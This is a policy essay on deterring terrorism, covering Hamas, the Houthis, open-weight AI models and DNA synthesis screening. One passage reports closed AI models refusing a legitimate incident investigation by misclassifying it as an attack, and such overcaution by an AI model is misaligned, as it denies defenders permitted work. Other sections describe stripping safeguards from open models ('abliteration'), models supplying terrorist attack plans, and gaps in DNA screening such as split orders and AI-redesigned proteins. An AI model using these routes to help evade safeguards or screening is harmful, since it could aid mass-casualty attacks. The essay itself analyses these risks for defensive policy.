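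Lupovici also argues that Israel kept relying on deterrence, even though each round of fighting had been followed by another, because Israelis had come to see their country as one that deters its enemies and interpreted events to fit that view. When Hamas stayed out of Israel's fighting with Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, in 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu attributed this to the losses Hamas had suffered in 2021.

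Hamas may instead have been waiting. Israeli soldiers later captured minutes of its leaders' meetings, and journalists who obtained them reported that, while preparing a much larger attack, Hamas had avoided clashes partly to convince Israel that it wanted calm. This closely resembles the temporary deterrence that Trager and Zagorcheva warned about.

Elli Lieberman argues in INSS's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* that Israel never deterred Hamas. He says Israel's threats lacked credibility because it had used limited operations and the Iron Dome missile defence system to avoid a costly ground war, and Hamas concluded that it would keep avoiding one. He thinks only defeat on the ground makes such threats believable, and cites the 1956 war with Egypt, after which the border stayed quiet for eleven years.

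Lieberman's own cases do not fit this pattern neatly. He acknowledges that Israel's larger victory over Egypt in 1967 deterred Egypt only briefly, while Hezbollah stayed relatively quiet for years after the 2006 war in Lebanon, which many Israeli analysts thought Israel had lost. He explains this difference partly by whether the winner knows when to stop. That is plausible, but it is hard to judge before a war how much victory will be enough.

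The October attack shows that Hamas had not permanently accepted Israel's limits, though threats may still have had some effect in the quieter years. Kirchofer wrote that deterrence seemed to be working "at least for the time being" and that violence would probably return if its causes remained. But counting quiet months was a poor way to measure Israel's safety, because the harm done in a single day could outweigh years of quiet.

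### The Houthis and the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control Yemen's capital and much of its population, though few countries recognise them as its government. In November 2023 they began attacking ships in and around the Red Sea, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. American and British air strikes from January 2024 did not stop the attacks. The Houthis paused them when a ceasefire began in Gaza in January 2025, and in March threatened to resume attacks on Israeli ships because Israel was blocking aid to the territory.

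On 15 March 2025 the United States began a much heavier bombing campaign against the Houthis. President Trump said he would hold Iran responsible for every shot they fired. By the end of April the Pentagon said it had hit more than 1,000 targets. The campaign cost over $1 billion, and the Houthis shot down several American drones. The Houthis reported that one strike on a fuel port had killed more than 70 people.

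On 6 May Oman announced a truce under which the United States and the Houthis would stop attacking each other. Trump said the Houthis had capitulated. The Houthis said the agreement did not cover Israel and kept firing missiles at it.

Under the truce, the Houthis could expect more bombing if they attacked American ships and none if they did not, and deterrence needs both expectations. But Iran was negotiating with Washington about its nuclear programme at the time and may have urged them to accept, so bombing is not the only possible explanation for the truce.

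The threat also protected very little beyond American ships. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two Greek-operated cargo ships, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, and killed several sailors. The United States did not resume its campaign. In late September the Houthis attacked the Dutch-flagged ship Minervagracht. Israel repeatedly bombed Houthi ports and power stations that summer, and in August it killed the Houthi prime minister, but the Houthis kept attacking Israel.

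The Houthis stopped their attacks after a new ceasefire began in Gaza in October 2025. In a letter to Hamas's military wing, which became public in November, the Houthi chief of staff said his forces would resume attacks if Israel returned to war in Gaza. Both of the Houthis' broad pauses in 2025 followed ceasefires there, while the American bombing campaign produced a narrower truce with the United States. Retaliation seems to have influenced whom the Houthis attacked more than whether they attacked. They may also have welcomed a reason to rest and rearm.

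### Attacks that never happen

Databases of attacks do not record the attacks that deterrence prevented. Suppose ten groups consider attacking and a threat of retaliation deters eight. The other two, who fear retaliation least, attack. The government retaliates, and they attack again. Researchers would find two cases of retaliation followed by more violence and no record of the eight groups that were deterred. Studies of what happens after retaliation can therefore underestimate how many attacks the threat of it prevents.

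The opposite mistake is to credit the threat with every quiet period. A group may be quiet because it is afraid, but also because it has run out of weapons, has got what it wanted, or is preparing a worse attack. Leaders' statements can help show which explanation is right. Egypt's president Nasser admitted publicly in the 1960s that his country was not ready to use force against Israel, although other Arab governments were pressing him to. The admission was embarrassing, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said after the 2006 war that he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers if he had known it would lead to such a war. Private records are better evidence, but they usually emerge only after deterrence has failed.

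The IRA, Hamas and the Houthis also had political aims and depended on a population for recruits, money or obedience. Dugan and Chenoweth think Israeli concessions worked because Palestinians who saw some benefit in peace became less willing to support attacks. A man who wants everyone dead has no such supporters to lose, and the rewards that sometimes helped with political groups, such as a troop withdrawal or a share of government, would not satisfy him. Evidence about those groups also cannot show how he would respond to a threat.

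## What open-weight AI models change

Most of the evidence on retaliation concerns groups with political aims. People who want mass death for its own sake have done much less harm, partly because few of them had the means. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run privately and modify, could give more of them the means.

### The argument and where it comes from

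The worry that these models weaken deterrence rests on four premises:

1. Catastrophic weapons have stayed with a few owners whom a victim could identify and deter.
2. AI models spread the ability to make or use such weapons to many more people.
3. Retaliation cannot deter some of those people.
4. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them or monitor how people use them.

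If all four are true, a country could suffer more catastrophic attacks even though its threats are as credible as ever.

The first premise is true of nuclear weapons, which only nine states have. It is less true of biological weapons, since Aum Shinrikyo grew germs and, if the Justice Department is right, a single Army laboratory employee sent the anthrax letters. The main limit on private biological attacks has been the difficulty of making and spreading a germ that kills many people. The argument about biology therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that AI reduces this difficulty.

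The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) stated the argument in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. He thinks people would destroy many cities there, because for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, someone in a large population will choose it. His term for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves is the "apocalyptic residual".

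He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

A technology can be this dangerous even if it is not very easy to use. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five people with some training could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. But if a similar team could make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

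Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to him, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. Asking for such data is reasonable for hacking and bombs, because attacks are frequent enough to count, but data on engineered pandemics would show nothing until the first attack succeeded.

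### Why one strategy treats states and terrorists differently

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence for powerful states and a different policy for everyone else. They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this has a reason not to start. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

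Deterrence of this kind works by influencing a state's intentions. "Rogue actors", including terrorist groups and small pariah states, are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would instead limit what such actors can do. They also think deterrence depends on these limits, because mutual threats of sabotage can keep the peace only while dangerous AI capabilities stay with rational actors.

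The difficulty of finding a terrorist, or his willingness to die, is a better reason to give up on deterring him than his unpredictability, because an unpredictable person may still be afraid of prison. These better reasons do not apply to a small pariah state, which has a capital and a government that wants to survive. So it makes sense to treat terrorists differently from great powers, but small states should be deterred as great powers are.

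Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track advanced AI chips as closely as enriched uranium. Tracking could limit who trains the most powerful models, but it would do little about a model that is already public and small enough to run on a laptop.

### The arithmetic of more attackers

The expected number of attempts at a catastrophic attack over some period, such as ten years, is:

N·h·[u + (1 − u)(1 − d)]

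N is the number of actors capable of an attack, and h is the share of them who would attack if nobody threatened retaliation. Of these hostile actors, a share u is undeterrable, meaning they would attack however certain and severe the retaliation. Threats stop a share d of the others. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | N | h | u | d | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
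| 100,000 people | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| The same people, with no threats | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| The same people, with perfect threats | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,800 people | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Half of the states would attack if they dared, compared with only one person in 10,000. But threats deter nearly all of the states, and there are so many people that they still make 56 times as many attempts as the states do.

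Threats still prevent 7.2 of the 10 attempts that the 100,000 people would otherwise make. Perfect threats would prevent only 0.8 more, while halving the number of capable people would prevent 1.4 more. That number would have to fall to about 1,800 to bring attempts back down to the 0.05 expected from the states.

However, most attempts may fail. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of the result. The formula covers only the rate of attempts. If states succeed in 90 percent of attempts and private attackers in 1 percent, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.045 from states and 0.028 from private attackers. If private attackers succeed in 2 percent of attempts, they are expected to carry out more successful attacks than states.

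The formula also treats skill and hostility as unrelated. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon has usually needed years of training, which also gave them a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. If an AI model replaces part of that training, the newly capable people may be more hostile on average than today's experts, and harder to deter. That would raise h and u as well as N. There is no data on this, and people who are too disturbed to complete a degree may also be unable to complete a weapon with a model's help.

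### How far open models lag behind

The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open models "pretty reliably" stay about six months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites an earlier estimate of six months to a year by Epoch AI, a research institute.

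The gap between open and closed models can be smaller for particular skills. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models of both kinds came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. OpenAI released the model even though its researchers concluded that doing so could add new biological risks. Leading Chinese open models already performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

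If open models trail closed ones by six months, restrictions on closed models mainly give defenders time. Casper considers the best closed models of mid-2026 far better than people at persistent hacking, and expects an open model to match them by around Christmas. Defenders would have about half a year to repair the weaknesses that the closed models could find. That is enough time to fix a lot of software, but usually not enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

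General test scores may also be a poor guide to what a model knows about weapons. Casper recommends that developers leave hazardous biological research out of a model's training data. A developer that did so could release a model that was excellent at programming but poor at virology. The lag in dangerous knowledge would then be longer than the lag in general ability.

### Removing the safeguards

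Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this training in an open model by changing its weights, a process usually called "abliteration". Many people who download models don't need to do this themselves, because others share already modified copies online. By late September 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Modified copies of popular models appear within three days of the original.

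The article covers a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. The researchers sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and in some they claimed outright to be terrorists. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing, a score that gave more weight to more serious subjects.

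Three in five models failed. Open and closed models scored about the same with their safeguards in place, but every model whose safeguards had been removed failed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97 with its original safeguards and about 3 without them.

The benchmark tests whether a model supplies what a user requests, but not whether the user could carry out an attack with the answer. A small model from 2024 that complies with every request may still contain very little information about making a weapon. The results are therefore good evidence that safeguards on open models fail, but they do not show that the models can help someone kill thousands of people.

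Closed models also give dangerous answers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked for them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. But a company can correct its closed model for every user at once, while people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the old version.

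### Whether advice is enough to make a weapon

A person with perfect instructions may still contaminate his samples, fail to buy what he needs or give up. The best test of how much AI helps is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

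Only four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

The results for single tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain each difference. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

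Given the trial's results, the models of mid-2025 probably could not turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist. The results are weaker evidence about how much those models could help a trained biologist who lacks one technique, or an organisation as well equipped as Aum. If open models trail closed ones by six months to a year, they have by now overtaken the closed models that Hong and colleagues tested.

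Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out its newest model helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. But state programmes already have laboratories and staff, and their governments have much to lose from retaliation. Zhang also cites the researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

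Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model. He lists six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time available. A chatbot can make up for missing knowledge and some missing skill, but it cannot supply a laboratory, and it helps only indirectly with money or with recruiting people who can keep a secret. Computer attacks, however, may require little beyond the model and some rented computers, so AI should help lone hackers sooner than lone biologists.

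### What a company can see

In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It said it had banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

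| | Closed model on the company's service | Open model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing dangerous requests | The company can monitor them | The developer sees nothing |
| Stopping the user | The company can ban the account | The developer has no account to ban |
| Alerting the authorities | The company can hand over records | The developer has no records |
| Fixing a weakness | One update reaches everybody | Old copies keep the weakness |
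| Withdrawing the model | The company can shut it down | Copies stay in use |

This matters for deterrence as well as prevention. A user who knows that a company keeps records of his requests has to expect a higher chance of being identified (*a* in the condition for deterrence). The records also expose him early in the plot, when a moderate punishment is most likely to stop him. Someone who downloads a model avoids both risks.

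Monitoring by companies has limits too. Anthropic can disclose only the misuse it finds, so readers of its report can't tell how much it missed. Most people who ask about dangerous germs have innocent reasons. Suppose 10 million people ask such questions and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that flags all ten planners and only 0.1 percent of the others would still flag 10,000 innocent people. A flag is therefore useful as a lead for investigators but far too weak to justify punishment. If the police treated a flag as proof, they would raise *f*, the chance of punishment for people who have done nothing.

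The fourth premise is also limited to the model itself. Nobody can monitor a private copy, but an attacker who uses one still has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and avoid alarming his family. Those activities can leave evidence, which investigators used to catch plotters long before chatbots existed. A hacker leaves less of it because he may be able to work entirely from his room.

### What terrorists have done with AI so far

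Terrorists already use AI. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one case, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he might have used AI to plan it.

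Tech Against Terrorism counted 30 cases worldwide in which attackers used AI, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The count doesn't show how many of those deaths AI caused. One case was the car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The plotters' "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device, but terrorists were building car bombs decades before chatbots existed, so he might have managed without one.

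In interviews, 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, told the researcher who wrote the Homeland Security Newswire article that the group had used major AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and keep its activities secret. One former commander said AI provided accuracy, while trial and error could be fatal.

The interviews cover one group and rely on what former members remember and choose to tell. The researcher could not compare it with an otherwise identical group that had no AI. But the former members describe practical, unglamorous uses, which makes their account more believable than a claim that AI had transformed the group. The researcher adds that none of these cases has reached the catastrophic scale that AI companies warn about.

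The AI tools named in these reports are mostly closed. The Red Fort plotters used ChatGPT, the Boko Haram interviewees described major commercial systems, and the Houthis reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket. Tech Against Terrorism's later report found no evidence that terrorists had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This finding probably refers to models without safeguards, since the organisation had already listed 30 cases of terrorists using AI.

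Terrorists have not yet needed open models. Closed ones are easier to use and usually more capable, and people can often bypass their safeguards. But the evidence about which models terrorists use is biased towards closed ones, because the companies that run them keep records of what users ask. If a man planned an attack with a model on his own laptop and wiped the disk, investigators might never learn that he had used AI. Better safeguards on closed models would also give terrorists more reason to switch to open ones.

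CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical, arguing that many predicted threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists have always preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference is a good reason to doubt that many groups will attempt an engineered plague, but not to doubt that they will use chatbots, which are cheap, accessible and easy to adapt.

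Past warnings also justify some caution. After 2001 the Bush administration feared that terrorists would soon have weapons of mass destruction, but over the next two decades they managed only crude ones, as Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts. The article still predicts that AI and synthetic biology will let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. It gives this warning more weight than the earlier one because it comes from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. That is only a modest reason to trust the warning, since these leaders know their products well but are not experts on terrorism.

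### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine testable predictions about how that attack will happen. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what mistakes led to it.

They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper says the attack will probably be cyber, biological or chemical. He expects the attacker to use either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks the risk is credible within a year or two, if not already, but does not claim to know when an attack will come.

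The prediction about models is cautious because it excludes only closed models with strong safeguards. An attack using a badly protected closed model would confirm it without showing that open weights were the problem. The threshold for a major attack is also much lower than the harm that worries Bostrom. Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, carried out without AI, injured thousands of people and would have easily passed it. A first major attack would therefore show that AI can assist serious terrorism, but not that an individual can now kill millions.

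Casper thinks a company can protect a closed model well if it leaves dangerous material out of the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitors both conversations and users. He considers open models much harder to protect. If he is right, a company that carefully protects its own model still cannot stop attackers from using a comparable open one.

### The dispute over releasing weights

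In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

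Both sides have money at stake, but their arguments still have to be judged on the evidence. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic's paid service competes with free ones.

The best evidence for the letter's argument comes from the attack on Hugging Face. When the company tried to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done, advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the work as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight Chinese models instead. Yacine Jernite, a researcher there, told CBS News that people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful", because a model that refuses everything suspicious also refuses legitimate work.

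This shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will examine malicious code. A company could meet that need without giving everyone such a model, by offering vetted investigators a less restricted version of a closed one. But Hugging Face needed help during an emergency, and a small hospital or a company in a country that Washington distrusts might never pass the vetting.

The argument about defence is strongest for software that its makers update often. Defenders can use a model to find a flaw, repair it once and send the repair to every user. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser can be resilient, but point out that flaws in power grids and water systems may go unrepaired for years. Defenders are even worse off in biology, because developing a treatment takes much longer than releasing a germ, and some viruses have no cure. A government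 could therefore reasonably welcome open models for computer security and still object to one that was unusually good at virology.

Supporters of release also argue that a new model adds little danger if similar ones are already public. Researchers call this added danger the release's marginal risk. The argument is sound for a single decision. If 100,000 people can already carry out an attack with existing models, another equally capable model leaves N almost unchanged.

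But the same reasoning, applied to every release, can justify a large increase. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the number of capable people by 60 percent. Each step may look tolerable compared with the previous model, but after ten models the number is about 110 times as high. Developers also have to compare a new model with what people could actually do before, and that baseline is hard to agree on. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises the choice between "open" and "closed" and proposes basing the degree of openness on an assessment of each model's risks. This assessment has to happen before release because nobody can recall a model afterwards.

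Open models do little to weaken the threat of retaliation against states. A government that uses a downloaded model to design a weapon has as much to lose from retaliation as before. States also remain better able than individuals to carry out a catastrophic attack, and the threat of retaliation is still the best-tested way to deter them.

But as more people become able to carry out such attacks, states could become harder to identify as the attackers. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, an aggressive attacker draws suspicion away from everyone whose attacks would leave similar evidence. With the numbers used earlier, states account for 0.05 of 2.85 expected attempts, or less than 2 percent. If an engineered disease broke out and the evidence fitted a state and a private attacker equally well, the victim would have little reason to suspect a state. In practice, a state's weapon would probably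 be more sophisticated than an amateur's, which would help investigators. A government planning such an attack therefore has a reason to make its weapon look as if an amateur made it with a downloaded model.

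## Making attacks fail and pressing those who supply the means

A government that cannot deter an attacker with threats can still try to make the attack fail. It can also put pressure on the companies, laboratories and governments whose products the attacker needs, since most of them don't want to help with the attack and have a lot to lose.

### Discouraging an attempt and stopping one

Denial lowers the attacker's chance of success, *s* in the condition for deterrence. An attacker who hears about the defences may decide an attempt is not worth making. If he tries anyway, the defences may stop him.

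Suppose ten people would each attempt one attack over a decade, with a 20 percent chance of success, so that two attacks succeed on average. If new defences cut that chance to 10 percent and all ten still try, one attack succeeds on average. If four give up, the average falls to 0.6. Only that last reduction of 0.4 depends on what the attackers know, believe or want. The defences work just as well against attackers who are suicidal, deluded or unaware of them, which is the main reason to prefer denial to punishment against people who want destruction.

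Discouraging attackers is less dependable. A low chance of success may deter an attacker who is indifferent to retaliation. But if he hates the world so much that refraining has negative value for him, he prefers to attack even with no chance of success.

Some attackers also gain from failed attacks, which can still bring fame or spread panic. No defence will discourage an attacker who values failure at 20 and refraining at 10. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but 32,000 took preventive antibiotics and cleaning postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A government can make failure less rewarding by giving foiled plotters little publicity.

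### Repeated attempts

Defences that stop almost every attack can still let one through if there are enough attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *s* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

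After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984, it announced that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. To keep the chance that any of 20 attempts succeeds down to 5 percent, defenders would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 390.

Reducing the number of attempts also helps. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, going from 20 attempts to five lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 64 to 23 percent. Threats of punishment are still useful alongside denial because they deter the attackers who fear retaliation.

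Real attempts are rarely independent. After a failure, defenders can close the gap the attacker used, but other attackers can learn from his mistakes. If one of them finds a supplier that never checks its orders and posts the name online, other attackers' chances rise too. Several layers of defence help, though less than multiplying their pass rates suggests. Three barriers that each let through 30 percent of attackers would together let through 2.7 percent if they were independent, but an attacker skilled enough to pass one will probably do better than average at the others.

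### Switching to softer targets

Attackers who meet a strong defence may choose another target or method. In the study that examined the 1986 raid on Libya, Enders and Sandler also found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

How much denial helps depends on what the attacker can do instead. Guards at one station may save nobody if the bomber simply goes to an unguarded station nearby. But an attacker who wants to kill millions has few methods to choose from. If he cannot get a contagious germ, he may have to settle for a gun or a truck, which would kill thousands of times fewer people. The case for denial is therefore strongest for the few weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

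### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists can order a stretch of DNA by sending its sequence to a company that makes it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* that companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse after scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesised material in 2002. Many companies now compare each order with databases of dangerous germs and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

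Anyone can copy the published sequence of a smallpox protein, but turning it into DNA takes a machine and chemicals. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore describes synthesis companies as one of the few chokepoints between knowing how to make a weapon and having one.

For two decades American DNA manufacturers screened orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, who works for one of them, calls this "largely an honor system". He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a firm that skips it may win the business. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and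 Recordkeeping* (2026).

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements, which come fully into force in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from approved suppliers.
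- Suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, to screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

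An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, so suppliers can no longer just declare that they comply.

### How someone could still get the DNA

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money. A supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirements to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do much of this. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

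California's own bill on gene synthesis companies and equipment, AB 1864, became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). The version that state senators considered in June would have barred suppliers from selling in California unless they followed the 2024 federal screening framework, which the November policy has since replaced.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by *Science*, gives three American researchers' views of new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that an attacker could order many short pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in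 use, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any.

Short pieces of DNA are getting easier to join. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new assembly techniques. As far as they know, no one works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

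AI also makes dangerous sequences harder to recognise. According to the Hindustan Times article, a study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, and the software makers had released fixes before the study appeared. But screening software will need more fixes as long as design tools keep improving.

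Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of DNA suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and 90 percent of those catch a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28 percent chance of getting the DNA he ordered, and a failed order may lead the police to him. If he knows which suppliers do not screen, his chance is close to 100 percent.

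For this reason, they also want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The federal policy may work against that aim because, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest researchers need the list to know where they may buy, but an attacker can also use it to guess which suppliers don't screen, although a supplier missing from the list may still do so.

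### Preparing for an outbreak

In the Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that neither punishment nor denial is enough to deter biological attacks. Punishment is difficult to threaten credibly when investigators may take a long time to find the attacker, who may have no state or be willing to take large risks. Germs also multiply, while the defences meant to deny an attacker success are scattered and slow. The report therefore recommends that the United States reduce the harm an attack can do and recover quickly, so that adversaries doubt an attack would "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits".

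This is mostly a form of denial, although they present it as an alternative, because denial includes convincing an attacker that he will achieve little. The Council on Strategic Risks uses the older term for similar plans in Britain. In a passage reprinted in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, it says the British biological security strategy implicitly takes "a deterrence-by-denial approach".

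**Early detection.** Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want laboratories across the country to test wastewater continuously. Some would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a germ that nobody was looking for. If infections double every four days, an outbreak noticed 20 days sooner will have one thirty-second as many cases at that point. They also propose a trust fund so that funding continues between emergencies.

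Researchers could prepare prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause epidemics, then adapt one when a new virus from that family appears. The report also proposes contracts with hospitals for emergency drug trials, and a reserve of biotechnology companies that would promise the government use of their laboratories and factories in a crisis. But even the first COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, reached the public about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. An engineered germ might also resist existing vaccines and drugs.

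Respirators, ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce infections before anyone knows what the germ is. Suppose each infected person would infect three others on average. If respirators cut transmission by half and cleaner air cuts the remainder by 40 percent, each person infects an average of 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. These measures do little against germs spread by food, water or insects, and respirators help only people who have them and wear them.

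### Whether resilience deters people who want destruction

Resilience should discourage a government that wants to use a germ for military advantage, because an outbreak that stayed small would give it little advantage and still expose it to retaliation. Phrases such as "strategic benefits" best describe what such a government wants. Yet Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base much of their case on attackers without a state, some of whom want no strategic benefit.

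Resilience may discourage people who value destruction if they want a permanent collapse, or if they are negative utilitarians who would rather do nothing than leave survivors to suffer.

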